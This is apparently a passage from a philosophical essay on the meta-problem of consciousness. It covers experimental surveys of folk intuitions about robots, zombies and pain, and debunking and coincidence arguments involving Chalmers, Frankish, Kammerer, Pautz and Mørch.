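Experimental philosophers, who test philosophical claims with surveys and experiments, have found other evidence that ordinary people lack the general category. In 2010 Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery described a simple robot to philosophers and to people without philosophical training. In one version the robot picked out a red box, and in another it received an electric shock and moved away. Most philosophers denied both that the robot saw red and that it felt pain. The other participants also tended to deny that it felt pain, but they generally agreed that it saw red.

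Philosophers group seeing red with feeling pain because there is something it is like to do either. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people do not, and instead distinguish states that are pleasant or unpleasant from states that are neither. Sytsma later revised this explanation, proposing that people think of colours and pains as qualities that exist independently of the mind. He still concluded that ordinary people lack the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, extended the robot study across cultures and drew the same conclusion. They argue that people without this concept can't think that phenomenal consciousness poses a problem.

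Chalmers replies that "see" can mean either having a visual experience or only detecting something, as when someone says that an automatic door has seen her coming. A participant who says that the robot sees red may only mean that it can tell the red box from the others. "Pain" suggests a feeling much more strongly. Chalmers had pointed out this difference between the two words in 1996, so the result did not surprise him. In 2020 he said that "experiencing red" is ambiguous too.

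He also denies that the problem depends on people having a general concept of experience. He thinks many or most people have concepts of particular experiences, such as feeling pain, and he takes no position on whether they have a concept that covers them all. The sense of acquaintance doesn't seem to require a general concept either. A man could find his toothache directly present and fully revealed without having asked what toothaches have in common with seeing red.

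The robot studies matter more for Kammerer, because the naive theory he posits includes a single concept of experience that applies to colours, noises and aches. If ordinary people have no such concept, that part of his theory is false. He could answer that the module uses the concept but people can't draw on it when they answer surveys. In that case, though, surveys can't support his theory either.

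A Polish article in the journal *Diametros*, *Czy istnieje potoczne pojęcie świadomości fenomenalnej?* ("Does the folk concept of phenomenal consciousness exist?"), reviews this research and raises serious doubts about whether the studies measure what their designers intended. It rejects the conclusion that laypeople fail to notice the felt side of consciousness, but leaves open whether they have the concept.

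Researchers have since studied beliefs about real machines rather than imaginary robots. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveys what AI researchers and the public believe about experience in such systems. These beliefs are about which things have experiences, and someone can be sure that a chatbot feels nothing, or that it feels a great deal, without finding her own feelings mysterious.

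### What people think science can explain

Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2018), in *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, studied a question closer to the hard problem. They recruited 317 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that science could one day fully explain each of 46 mental phenomena, such as falling in love, reaching for objects and using language. They also rated how uncomfortable the idea made them.

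Each participant then rated the same list on one of six further characteristics, including how complex each phenomenon was and whether only humans had it. The best predictor of doubt that science could explain a phenomenon was whether it involved "a feeling of what it is like" that only the person having it could know. Across the 46 items, ratings on this characteristic correlated at −0.67 with ratings of whether science could explain the item. Complexity made no significant difference.

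Experience therefore seems to make people more doubtful. But as Sytsma and Ozdemir pointed out, the average answer was on the optimistic side of the scale for the vast majority of items. A person can think that love will be harder to explain than reaching for a cup and still believe that scientists will eventually explain both. In a later study in the series, which used a longer list, only 7% of participants denied that science could one day fully explain having headaches, and 8% denied it for telling temperature by touch.

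The low figure for headaches is a difficulty for the view that the sense of acquaintance makes ordinary people doubt that science can explain mental states. A headache is as good an example as any of a state that seems directly present. Participants were more doubtful that science could explain love at first sight or a spiritual transformation. Gottlieb and Lombrozo also found more doubt about phenomena that people can control deliberately and those that make humans exceptional, neither of which has much to do with acquaintance. But people who say that science could fully explain headaches may be thinking of what causes and cures them. Chalmers's patient with the burnt finger could accept a full explanation of that kind and still wonder why the burn hurts.

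In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* (2021), Díaz tried to get around this by asking about pain itself. He told 58 people that every pain involves activity in a part of the brain called the dorsal posterior insula, and that the exact location of the activity determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. He also told them that water consists of H2O. He then asked whether brain activity fully explains the properties of pain, and 81% agreed that it does. When he asked whether the feeling of pain is just this activity, 79% agreed. He also asked the corresponding questions about water, and average agreement was about the same.

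To test whether the scientific details had pushed people towards agreement, Díaz gave 64 other people either all of the information, some of it or none. The amount of information made no significant difference, and about four in five still agreed with each statement about pain. But this time they agreed more strongly with the statements about water than with those about pain.

The results changed when Díaz pointed out the philosophical issue. He told 60 people that pain is subjective and brain activity is objective, and that it remains controversial whether they are the same thing. Only 47% then agreed that brain activity fully explains pain, and 57% that pain is just brain activity. Díaz looked at the reasons given by the 26 people who rejected the second statement. He and two other readers classified 15 of the answers as expressing a problem intuition, such as that pain is more than neural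 activity, and 15 as complaints that the science is still immature, with four answers counted as both. The readers often disagreed, and Díaz warns against drawing strong conclusions from the classification.

In Díaz's last study, 119 people rated four statements, two asserting a gap between pain and the brain and two denying it. On the combined scale, 41% leaned towards a gap, 48% leaned against it and 11% were at the midpoint. Those who thought more highly of the science were less likely to see a gap. Díaz concludes that problem intuitions are not widespread, and that people who report them are mostly judging the science rather than consciousness.

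The first half of this conclusion depends on the study. In *Zombie Intuitions*, Fischer and Sytsma cite Díaz's work and say that no problem intuition was shared by more than a quarter of the participants in any study. That fits his first two studies, but in the third about half rejected the claim that brain activity fully explains pain, and in the fourth 41% leaned towards an explanatory gap. The average participant in the fourth study slightly agreed both that brain activity fully explains the properties of pain and that it can't explain what pain is like. Perhaps people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, or perhaps they were distinguishing, as Chalmers does, between explaining what pain does and explaining how it feels.

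The second half of the conclusion is also uncertain, because seeing a gap may lead people to doubt the science, rather than the other way around. Someone who already feels that pain can't be brain activity will probably think less of research that suggests it is. Díaz tested this possibility with a measure of how much people attend to their inner lives, but that measure has problems.

### Zombies and duplicates

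Fischer and Sytsma studied intuitions about zombies and suspected that the word itself misleads people. Film zombies have rotting bodies and blank faces, and they seem to have no inner life. Philosophers' zombies have healthy bodies, but on their view people can't entirely ignore the film version, so they accept too easily that the creature feels nothing.

In a preliminary study, Fischer and Sytsma found that they couldn't simply ask whether zombies are conceivable, because about a quarter of participants said that a scenario was both contradictory and conceivable, or neither. For their main experiment they therefore told people about scientists who copy a person's body and brain molecule by molecule. The copy behaves just like the original, but "all is dark inside". Half the participants read about a "zombie" and half about a "duplicate". All the participants then said how far they agreed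 with various statements, for example that the copy would be capable of conscious experiences.

Of the 638 eligible participants, who had come for a free online personality test, 247 passed the checks on attention and understanding. The main comparison used the 188 who explicitly accepted that the copy had the same kind of brain and behaved the same way.

| Statement | Disagreed when the copy was a "zombie" | Disagreed when it was a "duplicate" |
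|---|---|---|
| It would be capable of conscious experiences | 32% | 20% |
| It would have an inner mental life, including feelings | 40% | 20% |
| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31% | 16% |

Fischer and Sytsma conclude that the word "zombie" accounts for up to half of the apparent conceivability of zombies, and that most laypeople cannot conceive of them. More religious participants were slightly more likely to say that the copy lacked consciousness. Education and scientific training made no significant difference.

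Chalmers (2022), in *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, accepts the results but thinks they have little to do with his argument. Philosophers define a zombie as lacking consciousness, so of course people are more likely to say that a zombie lacks it. He too would say that a duplicate of himself would be conscious, because he thinks it would be in any world much like ours. But the zombie argument requires only that one can coherently imagine a duplicate that isn't conscious. He adds that philosophers made the argument for years with labels such as "imitation man", and it seemed no less effective.

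Frankish (2022) is an illusionist and doesn't want to defend zombies, but he finds a related weakness. To conceive of a zombie, a person has to be willing to imagine different laws of nature, as she would to imagine an exact copy of a fire that doesn't burn. Participants may instead have imagined a copy of a person in a world with our laws. Frankish says that laypeople often take physicalism to mean that mental states depend on physical ones, not that they are physical. Someone with this view will expect the copy to be conscious, even though she thinks its consciousness is something over and above its brain. Some of the people Fischer and Sytsma count as unable to conceive of zombies may therefore be dualists.

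Fischer and Sytsma also cite a 2014 study by Anthony Peressini, who asked students more directly about possibility. One question was whether there could be a medical procedure that would "remove your inner experience without affecting your brain". Only 8% of the students accepted one of the two possibilities he described, and only 12% accepted the other. These questions come closer to what Chalmers wants, but a student asked about a medical procedure is likely to consider what doctors could do rather than what she can coherently imagine.

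Judgments about zombies are poor evidence about the sense of acquaintance because they concern whether another being has experiences, not how a person's own experiences seem to her. Anna could have the strongest possible impression that her toothache is present and fully revealed, yet still expect every duplicate of her to have a toothache too.

The psychologist Iris Berent used both the zombie and Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, in experiments that Neuroscience News reported in 2024. She attributes people's intuitions about these cases to an innate tendency to think of minds as separate from bodies. If this tendency exists, the intuitions should be common, and a debunking explanation could still be based on the design of the mind. The tendency might also be compatible with Díaz's results, because people who learned at school that the brain produces pain may say so in a survey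 while still tending to think otherwise. But if people separate minds from bodies in general, the belief that Paris is in France should seem as non-physical to them as a headache. Berent's explanation therefore needs something more to explain why people find experience especially puzzling.

### Philosophers' answers and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers answer very differently from the public. In the first PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, which David Bourget and Chalmers published in 2014, about 60% said that zombies are conceivable and 16% that they are not. In the second survey, from 2020, about 62% accepted or leaned towards the view that there is a hard problem of consciousness, and about 30% rejected or leaned against it.

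Philosophical training could explain this contrast either by creating the intuitions or by helping people notice and express intuitions they already had. People who find consciousness puzzling may also be more likely to become philosophers. The surveys do not distinguish between these explanations because they record considered opinions. Irvine points out that people differ both in whether they have an intuition and in how much weight they give it. A physicalist who answers that there is no hard problem may still find dualism intuitive but have decided to ignore that intuition.

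Chalmers relies on this distinction between an intuition and a considered opinion. On his account, other beliefs can outweigh a problem intuition, which may not show until something prompts it. In *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?*, as Díaz quotes him, he claims that "a good majority of people" tend to report such intuitions, though he commits himself only to the claim about reflective present-day Westerners. Sękowski and Rorot give some anecdotal support. Non-philosophers whom one of them prompted in conversation said things like "Okay, so this is what the brain does, but how do I experience X?"

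Díaz's third study fits this picture, since many more people denied that pain reduces to brain activity after he pointed out the difference between them. But he also told them that the matter was controversial, and people may move towards the middle of a scale whenever they hear that experts disagree. He could have tested this by telling another group that it is controversial whether water is H2O. If that made people equally doubtful about water, the prompt would have created the doubt about pain rather than revealed it.

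He did test whether reflective people have more problem intuitions, and found no significant relationship. He measured reflection with four trick questions, such as what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place (second). These questions test whether people check their first answer. Chalmers presumably meant people who have thought about their own minds, and a person can be good at trick questions without having done that.

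The qualification about Western cultures matters more for the theories. If most reflective Westerners have these intuitions, the meta-problem is worth solving, but that doesn't show that the solution lies in the design of the human mind. Those Westerners may also share a history of Christian belief in souls and a school system influenced by Descartes, and either could be the source of the intuitions.

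### The nearest tests of acquaintance

None of these researchers asked people whether their experiences seem directly present to them or seem to show their full nature. Three findings are more relevant to the sense of acquaintance than the rest.

In a follow-up study, Gottlieb and Lombrozo took the best predictor of doubt that science could explain a phenomenon and divided it into three parts. A new group of 218 people rated the same 46 phenomena. Some rated whether only the person having the experience can truly know that she is having it, some whether she can know it by introspection, and some whether there is a feeling of what it is like. When all three were used together to predict this doubt, private knowledge was the strongest predictor, introspection came second, and having a feeling added nothing significant.

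This gives some support to the view that people are puzzled by how they know their experiences, and not only by the feelings themselves. But the three sets of ratings were so closely related that it is hard to separate their effects with only 46 items. Private knowledge is also different from acquaintance. If a woman thinks of a number and tells nobody, others can only guess it, but the number need not seem present to her the way a pain does.

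Díaz came closest to using the word "acquaintance." He treated an "inward thinking" score as a measure of how well acquainted people are with their conscious experience, and found that it didn't predict problem intuitions. The score came from a scale that psychologists use to study people who have trouble identifying their emotions. Participants rated statements such as "I can feel close to someone, even in moments of silence." Someone who scores low may take little interest in feelings, but the pain of a stubbed toe will presumably seem as present to her as to anyone else. The result therefore provides very little evidence about whether the sense of acquaintance causes problem intuitions, and it can't rule out that such a sense leads people to distrust the science.

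The third finding comes from *Science Can Explain Other People's Minds, But Not Mine* (Gouveia, 2019), a master's thesis in psychology at the University of Lisbon. Gouveia studied differences between what people believe science can explain about themselves and about others. The sense of acquaintance would predict the difference in the title, because Anna seems to be in direct contact with her own pain but not with Ben's. Vanity would predict it too, since many people think they are more complicated than everyone else. One could separate the two explanations by comparing sensations with character traits, because vanity should make people think that science can't explain traits such as their generosity, while acquaintance should matter mainly for sensations such as toothaches.

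### An experiment on presentation and revelation

Sękowski and Rorot recommend studying what people believe about experience rather than whether they find it problematic. Presentation and revelation are two such beliefs, and researchers could test them separately.

Participants would hold an ice cube and answer two questions about the cold feeling. The first, about presentation, is whether it could turn out that they only seem to be feeling something. The second, about revelation, is whether there could be something about the feeling itself, rather than its causes, that they could never discover by attending to it. They would answer similar questions about the colour of a cup in front of them and about their belief that Paris is in France. If people have a sense of acquaintance specifically with experiences, they should answer "no" to both questions much more often about the cold feeling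 than about the cup or the belief.

Since laypeople struggled with the word "conceivable", the researchers would first need to check that participants understood the questions. They could ask about a pebble in a closed hand and about a perfect circle. The pebble should seem undeniably there but not fully revealed, and the reverse should be true of the circle. Participants who gave the same answers about both would probably have missed the distinction.

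The researchers would then try to weaken each impression without affecting the other. One group would eat a fruit-flavoured sweet while holding their noses and then let go. They would experience most of the flavour only after letting go, and so learn that what they had always called taste is largely smell, which they had never discovered by attending to the flavour. This should weaken the sense of revelation but give them no reason to doubt that they tasted something. A second group would do the test with a card at the edge of their view, and many would discover that they don't see colour there as they had thought. This should weaken the sense of presentation, because they apparently lacked an experience they had seemed to have.

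Finally, the researchers would ask everyone whether the cold feeling could be nothing more than brain activity, and whether they can make sense of the claim that nobody has ever felt anything. If revelation makes experience seem non-physical, the people who ate the sweet should become more willing to accept that the feeling is brain activity. If presentation makes experience seem undeniable, the people who saw the card should find it easier to understand the claim that nobody has felt anything. A control group would do neither task, and the researchers would ask everyone again a month later to see whether the impressions had returned.

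Most of the questions use only words for feeling and knowing, so researchers could translate them into languages that have no noun for experience. They could also ask people with little schooling. Schwarz's and Kammerer's theories predict that the contrast between the cold, the cup and the belief would appear in all these groups. If it appeared only among people who had studied philosophy or grown up with a doctrine of the soul, neither theory could explain why.

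## Whether explaining the sense of acquaintance would show it to be an illusion

Suppose psychologists confirm Kammerer's theory or one like it. They can then explain Anna's sense of acquaintance with her toothache without mentioning experience, and it isn't obvious that she should still believe she feels anything. Frankish (2019), in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, calls this difficulty the "hard meta-problem" and asks what could justify her confidence once someone has explained away all her intuitions. He expects any answer to require ambitious metaphysics, such as a non-physical mind, and finds it less extravagant to conclude that consciousness is an illusion.

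### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. If a man believes that his neighbour is a thief only because he dreamt it, he has no good reason to believe it. The philosopher Richard Joyce argues that evolutionary pressures gave people their moral beliefs, and that those beliefs are therefore unjustified. Critics of religion argue similarly about belief in God. Chalmers sets out a parallel argument about consciousness:

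1. Our beliefs about consciousness have a correct explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If they have such an explanation, they are unjustified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are unjustified.

A solution to the meta-problem seems to supply the first premise. The second rests on the idea that if experience played no part in forming these beliefs, they could be right only by luck. The conclusion does not establish illusionism, because an unjustified belief can still be true, but someone who accepted the conclusion would have little reason left to resist illusionism.

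Both premises depend on what "independent" means, and Chalmers uses beliefs about tables to separate four senses. Suppose Anna believes there is a table in front of her. A neuroscientist could explain her belief by describing her brain activity without mentioning the table, so the explanation is descriptively independent of the table. The same activity could have occurred without a table, perhaps in a vivid dream, so the explanation is also modally independent. Neither kind of independence gives Anna reason to doubt her belief, because the table caused the activity. The explanation would be causally independent only if the table had played no part in causing her belief, as when someone hallucinates a table in a dark room that happens to contain one.

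A physicist could also trace Anna's belief back to light bouncing off a large collection of particles, without using the word "table". But those particles make up the table, so this explanation is not constitutively independent of the table.

A topic-neutral explanation of our intuitions about consciousness is descriptively independent of consciousness by definition. If zombies are possible, it is modally independent too. But the example of the table shows that these kinds of independence don't make a belief unjustified. The second premise is plausible only if consciousness neither causes nor makes up any part of what the explanation describes, and solving the meta-problem wouldn't show that. Chalmers concludes that no single sense of "independent" makes both premises plausible.

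Chalmers also replies that solving the meta-problem would explain only Anna's intuitions, and the argument is about her beliefs. He thinks that her belief that she has a toothache consists partly of the toothache. An illusionist would answer that nobody has beliefs of this kind and that Anna is in the same position as her zombie twin.

### Whether acquaintance can justify the belief

Chalmers's remaining reply appeals to acquaintance itself. He argued in *The Conscious Mind* that Anna's acquaintance with her toothache justifies her belief that she has one, whatever caused the belief. Even if the ache played no part in causing the belief, she would still be justified as long as the processes that did cause it left her acquaintance intact.

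This seems to beg the question. The main reason to think Anna is acquainted with her toothache is that she seems to be, and the psychologists have explained that impression without assuming it is accurate. If Kammerer is right, the module would produce the same impression in someone who had never been acquainted with anything.

However, Chalmers doesn't need to prove that acquaintance exists to resist the debunking argument. If Anna is acquainted with her toothache, and acquaintance justifies beliefs, then the second premise is false. A debunker who insists on the premise has to assume she isn't acquainted with it, which begs the question against Chalmers. So the argument can't refute a realist who believes in acquaintance.

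But the reply doesn't help someone who is undecided. She learns only that her beliefs are justified if she is acquainted with her experiences, and she wanted to know whether she is. A woman convinced that God speaks to her could use the same defence, telling a psychologist that her direct contact with God justifies her belief, whatever makes people believe in gods. The psychologist can't refute her by explaining her belief, but her answer gives him no reason to share it. Chalmers could say that a toothache is far more obvious than the presence of God, but a theory like Kammerer's would explain why the toothache seems more obvious.

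Having a justification for a belief is also different from holding the belief because of that justification. A juror might have conclusive evidence of guilt but vote to convict because she dislikes the defendant's accent. The evidence supports her verdict, but it isn't why she reached it. If Anna's toothache has no effect on what she believes, her acquaintance with it may likewise support her belief without being why she holds it. Chalmers can answer that the ache is part of the belief, so the two are more closely connected than the evidence and the verdict. Even so, the ache would have no effect on her readiness to say "I have a toothache."

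In *Consciousness and Coincidence*, Pautz (2020) is inclined to think that no argument could overturn Anna's justification for believing that she is having an experience, although a good argument could overturn her justification for believing that something red is in front of her. Chalmers explains the contrast by saying that we are acquainted with our experiences but not with the things around us. Pautz objects by imagining a world in which people are acquainted with the redness of tomatoes. If someone there heard strong but misleading arguments that nothing has a colour, she should become less confident that the tomato is red, so acquaintance doesn't by itself protect a belief from argument.

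Pautz also considers the proposal that every truth about a person's experience is automatically part of her evidence. But the person would then have the best possible justification for believing even obscure truths, such as the exact ratio between the loudness of two sounds. He suggests that our certainty that we are conscious may have no explanation. Even if we have only ordinary reasons to believe it, which further evidence could in principle outweigh, he would still reject illusionism.

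Giustina's theory seems to offer a stronger defence, because she thinks that the most basic kind of introspection gives infallible knowledge of experience. In *The Realist Dilemma*, Beghetto (2024) argues that her theory faces a dilemma over what "infallible" means. On one notion of infallibility, illusionism remains coherent. For example, an illusionist can agree that nobody could be acquainted with an ache that doesn't exist, and add that nobody is acquainted with any ache. On the other notion, Beghetto argues, it is doubtful that introspection gives infallible knowledge at all.

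### The coincidence argument

Chalmers thinks that any of his three replies can block the debunking argument, but he admits that some discomfort remains. He turns it into a second argument:

1. Our intuitions about consciousness have an explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If they have such an explanation and are correct, it is a coincidence that they are correct.
3. Their being correct would not be a coincidence.
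4. So they are not correct.

This argument concerns intuitions, which Anna shares with her zombie twin, so saying that her beliefs contain experiences doesn't answer it. Appealing to acquaintance doesn't answer it either, because the argument makes no claim about justification. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expressed the underlying thought scornfully in a 2008 essay that Chalmers quotes. He argued that if consciousness has no effects, Chalmers's brain writes papers about consciousness for no valid reason, and the papers are right "by a separate and additional miracle".

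A realist can again ask what "independent" means. If experience causes the intuitions, their correctness is no coincidence. A realist who denies that experience causes them can appeal to laws of nature that match each kind of brain process with a suitable experience. But then we seem lucky to have those laws, since under different ones the processes that now come with pain might have come with pleasure, or with no feeling at all.

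### Six ways consciousness could relate to our intuitions

The coincidence is more or less serious depending on how consciousness relates to the processes that produce our intuitions. Suppose Anna burns her finger. Her brain registers the damage, and a simplified introspective model then represents her as being in a state that feels terrible. Chalmers lists six possible views of her pain.

1. **No solution exists.** Nobody can explain Anna's intuitions in topic-neutral terms, so neither argument against realism gets started. But some of what people say would then escape the kind of explanation that cognitive scientists expect to find for all other behaviour. Chalmers thinks it is far from clear how this could work.
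2. **Consciousness correlates with the processes.** Anna's pain accompanies what happens in her brain but has no effect on it. This view faces the coincidence in its plainest form, unless someone finds a deep principle that connects the two.
3. **Consciousness realizes the processes.** The pain itself does some of the causal work that the topic-neutral explanation describes.
4. **Consciousness does not exist.** The model represents Anna as being in a special state, but nobody is ever in such a state. This is strong illusionism.
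5. **Consciousness is the lower-order state**, meaning the state that the model represents. Anna's pain is her brain's registering of the damage, which the model wrongly depicts as simple and non-physical.
6. **Consciousness is the higher-order state**, meaning the introspective representation. Anna's pain is her brain's representing her as being in a special state. Chalmers objects that this confuses a representation with what it represents, which is like confusing Paris with a map of Paris. It also implies that an animal without an introspective model feels nothing.

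People who hold any of the last three views can agree that Anna's brain registers damage and represents her as having a simple, special property, which she doesn't have. They disagree about whether to call the registering, the representing or the property "consciousness". Chalmers argues that the word should refer to whatever our introspective concepts are supposed to pick out, which is the special property, so anyone who denies that this property exists should be a strong illusionist. Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, says that every plausible physicalist theory contains some illusionism, and that some contain so much that the difference between weak and strong illusionism is only verbal.

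Identifying pain with the lower-order state is a familiar kind of physicalism, close to Balog's and Papineau's. Chalmers thinks it faces the dilemma he raised against the phenomenal concept strategy. He thinks the two most important options are strong illusionism and realizationism, the view that consciousness realizes the processes.

### Realizationism and phenomenal powers

Something realizes a process if it carries the process out. A laptop or a person with a pencil can run the same chess program, and a description of the program needn't mention either. Realizationists think a topic-neutral explanation of Anna's intuitions is like that description. On their view, consciousness carries out the process that the explanation describes, so her intuitions causally depend on consciousness.

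Interactionist dualists and panpsychists can accept this, as can physicalists who think that consciousness is essentially a biological or quantum process. Chalmers is attracted to the idea that experience plays the causal role wherever information is available to a person for reasoning and speech. Introspection might then represent experience as simple because experience really is simple. He grants that it is hard to see how experience could play exactly the role required.

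Some of the coincidence also remains under realizationism. The chess program explains why the person with the pencil moved her bishop, and a laptop running it would have made the same move. Similarly, the structure of what happens in Anna seems to explain why she says she is in pain, which makes consciousness look like "a fortunate and optional extra".

In *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Mørch tries to remove this appearance. She thinks experiences have their effects because of how they feel. Pain makes people try to avoid it because it feels bad, and nothing that felt like that could have had a different effect. If pain has any power over people at all, she says, we can't conceive of it making someone pursue it or remain indifferent to it, unless another motive interferes. She contrasts this with a billiard ball, which we can conceive of passing through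 other balls without moving them, even if billiard balls have real causal powers. She argues separately for the assumption that pain has some power.

Mørch moves from pain to intuitions about consciousness by drawing on a similar view that Harold Langsam published in 2011. When Anna attends to the world, an experience of red makes her believe that something red is in front of her. When she turns her attention inward, the same experience makes her believe that the experience exists and has a certain quality. That quality seems very unlike any she believes physical things have, which would largely explain why experience puzzles her. If an experience has to produce such beliefs when a person attends to it, it is no accident that the beliefs are correct.

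Mørch admits that this case is less clear than the case of pain, because it is less obviously inconceivable that someone could attend to an experience without coming to believe in it. She suggests that this is partly because we don't understand well what attention and belief are. Her view also seems to show at most that pain must produce an effort to avoid it, since we can easily conceive of the effort failing to move the body. She expects to need panpsychism to connect experience with the physical behaviour that the meta-problem is about.

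Mørch needs panpsychism for another reason. Even if experiences must produce the intuitions, something else might be able to produce them too, and it would then be lucky that experiences did. To rule this out, she proposes that all causal powers belong to experiences. On her preferred form of panpsychism, physics describes only the structure of matter, and experiences are what has this structure. She argues that this view still needs phenomenal powers. Without them, whatever produced the intuitions would still consist of experiences, but they could have been the wrong ones, such as experiences that nobody was attending to, and it would still be luck that the intuitions were justified.

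If Mørch is right, the coincidence disappears. Her example of pain is persuasive, but she needs the same necessity to hold for beliefs, where she finds it harder to see. An illusionist can also say that our judgments about what pain must do come from the same naive theory of mind as our other intuitions, so they can't show what pain is really like. Physicalists can accept part of her view without the panpsychism. In *A posteriori Russellian physicalism*, Botin combines a Russellian view of physics with the phenomenal concept strategy, and argues that the standard physicalist versions of each can't solve the meta-problem.

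### Pautz on where the coincidence lies

Chalmers traces the coincidence to the possibility that the same processes could have occurred without consciousness. Pautz doubts that this possibility is enough to create a coincidence. Suppose that pain is identical to a certain carbon-based brain state. Silicon creatures might then carry out the same processes and say the same things without ever being in pain. But a physicalist who believes this can regard the difference between carbon and silicon as trivial. On this view, the silicon creatures' states would matter just as much as ours, and the creatures would know those states just as well as we know our own, so there is nothing miraculous about our processes running on carbon.

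Pautz finds a more troubling coincidence in "normative harmony", the fit between what experiences give us reason to do and what we actually do. A person who tastes rotten flesh has a reason to stop eating, and she stops. Pautz assumes that experiences are distinct from physical states, that they give us reasons by their nature, and that only physical causes affect behaviour. On these assumptions, the laws connecting brains with experiences could have been different, so that oranges tasted like rotten flesh and people still ate them eagerly and praised the flavour. A physicalist who says that the laws could not have been different still has to accept, without explanation, that they always match the right experience with the right behaviour.

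Mørch's view could explain the harmony, because she holds that the feeling itself causes behavior and that nothing so unpleasant could attract people. Physicalists who identify experiences with brain states can avoid the problem by denying that any experience is good or bad in itself. On their view, a taste is bad because people are disposed to avoid it. Pautz can't accept this, because he thinks some experiences are obviously bad in themselves.

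Strong illusionists don't have to explain why our experiences fit our behaviour, since they think we have no experiences. But Pautz doubts that this helps. On their view, nobody has ever been aware of redness as a simple quality, and he thinks that neither this awareness nor the quality can be defined in other terms, so it is hard to see how a brain could represent someone as being aware of it. Kammerer has part of an answer, because his naive theory defines experience in terms of appearance and resemblance, but he would still have to explain how the brain represents simple redness. Pautz adds that if the illusion of pain by its nature gives people a reason to avoid it, illusionists face the problem of harmony again.

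### The argument from pain

Chalmers's own argument against strong illusionism is that people sometimes feel pain, and nobody would if strong illusionism were true. He models it on G.E. Moore's proof of an external world, in which Moore held up his hands. In both arguments, the premise is meant to be more obvious than any philosophical theory that conflicts with it.

Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, goes further and argues that we can reject strong illusionism a priori, meaning without observation or experiment. She also says that strong illusionism undermines its proponents' moral concerns. For example, a strong illusionist who campaigns against factory farming can't give the usual reason, that the animals suffer.

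Chalmers thinks it isn't enough for a strong illusionist to accept that people feel pain in a merely functional sense, because it seems obvious that pain hurts. She has to reply that this is false even though it seems obvious.

Solving the meta-problem would make that answer stronger. A sceptic who asks Moore how he knows he isn't dreaming describes only a possibility, whereas an illusionist would have a tested explanation of why people find it obvious that they feel pain, and could predict that they would refuse to believe her. Chalmers accepts that illusionism predicts this, but says his evidence against it is that people feel pain, not that they find it obvious. In *How can you be so sure?* (2022), Kammerer denies that the premise that people feel pain has the support the argument needs.

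Explaining the sense of acquaintance would not by itself settle whether it is an illusion, because a realist could accept the whole explanation. If Kammerer's module would make Anna judge that she is in pain whether or not she is, her judgment is not evidence for either realism or illusionism. Illusionists can argue that their theory is simpler, since it explains the same judgments without supposing that anyone has experiences. But a simpler theory is better only if it accounts for all the data, and realists and illusionists disagree about whether experiences are among the data.

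For illusionists, the data are what Anna says, judges and does, and what happens in her brain. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, grants that people have a powerful intuition that experience is real, but argues that while the neuroscience of consciousness is still so rudimentary, it is more rational not to trust this intuition and to see how far illusionist research can get. He thinks anyone who includes experience itself among the things to be explained has already assumed illusionism is false.

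Chalmers holds that the pain in Anna's finger is a further datum, and that a theory that denies it is wrong even if it predicts everything she says. He admits that the illusionist has the more interesting side, and that neither side can yet answer the charge of absurdity. He thinks an illusionist would have to explain how having a mind without experience could be like *this*, and a realist would have to show that the processes behind our intuitions depend on experience by their nature.

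## How the test bears on theories of consciousness and on machines

A realist who thinks that our intuitions depend on experience has to say what experience depends on in the brain. Scientists and philosophers have proposed many candidates, and the meta-problem offers a way to check them. According to Chalmers, anyone who proposes that a mechanism, M, is the basis of consciousness must explain how M plays a central role in bringing about our judgments about consciousness. He calls this the meta-problem challenge.

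He asks about M rather than consciousness because many theories leave it unclear how the two relate. Someone who thinks a certain brain process always accompanies experience may be a materialist or a dualist, or may think experience has no effects. In each case, we can ask whether that process helps produce what people say.

### Why a realist should expect a connection

Anna's reports about her burnt finger follow her pain closely. She says it throbs when it throbs, and she stops complaining when the pain stops. This match would be very strange if whatever the pain depends on had no part in producing her reports. Chalmers does not expect M to explain the reports completely, because Anna also has to introspect. Similarly, her eyes play a central role when she describes a painting, but her vocabulary matters too.

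The 2018 challenge grew out of the Coherence Test in Chalmers's 1990 paper. A theory can meet the challenge without solving the hard problem, but the earlier test also required it to explain why we are conscious. Functionalism, which defines mental states by their causal roles, did well at explaining what we say about consciousness but failed the test because it doesn't explain why any causal role should come with experience. Chalmers admitted in 1990 that he could not prove that a correct theory must pass the test. He also left "coherence" undefined and hoped that applying the test to particular theories would clarify it.

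*Two Caveats to the Meta-Problem Challenge* (2020) questions whether we should expect the connection. The mechanism that makes mental contents conscious may be neutral about what those contents are. If M is neutral in this way, studying it won't explain why people have puzzled thoughts about consciousness, just as studying a printing press won't explain why a hymn it printed mentions angels. The article also argues that problem intuitions deserve no special weight as evidence about the hard problem.

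The comparison with the press is a good reason not to expect M to explain every detail of what people find puzzling. But besides reporting the contents of their experiences, people report that they are having experiences, whatever the content. A neutral mechanism could still help to explain those reports, just as a press leaves the same kind of ink on everything it prints. A theory therefore has a much more serious problem if M contributes nothing to such reports than if M contributes something and leaves the rest to introspection.

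### Theories based on biology or integration

John Searle and Ned Block have suggested that consciousness may depend on the biochemistry of the brain. On this view, a silicon copy of Anna with the same functional organisation might feel nothing. Chalmers objected in 1990 that Anna's claims about consciousness depend on that organisation, so the copy would make the same claims. Terence Horgan had proposed testing whether Martians with a different physiology have feelings by checking whether they are as puzzled about consciousness as we are. But Martians who share our functional organisation would be puzzled whether or not they felt anything.

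In reply to a similar argument, Block had said that biochemistry could still make a causal difference. Chalmers answered that it couldn't make a difference to the claims, since the copy makes them too. He allowed that biochemistry might settle some details that people can hardly put into words, such as what distinguishes a sensation of red from one of green.

In 2018 he was more accommodating to biological theories. A defender of such a theory can say that biochemistry causes our reports even though something else would cause a silicon creature's, just as petrol moves one car even though a battery moves another. This is a form of realizationism, and its defender still has to explain why we were lucky enough to be made of the right material.

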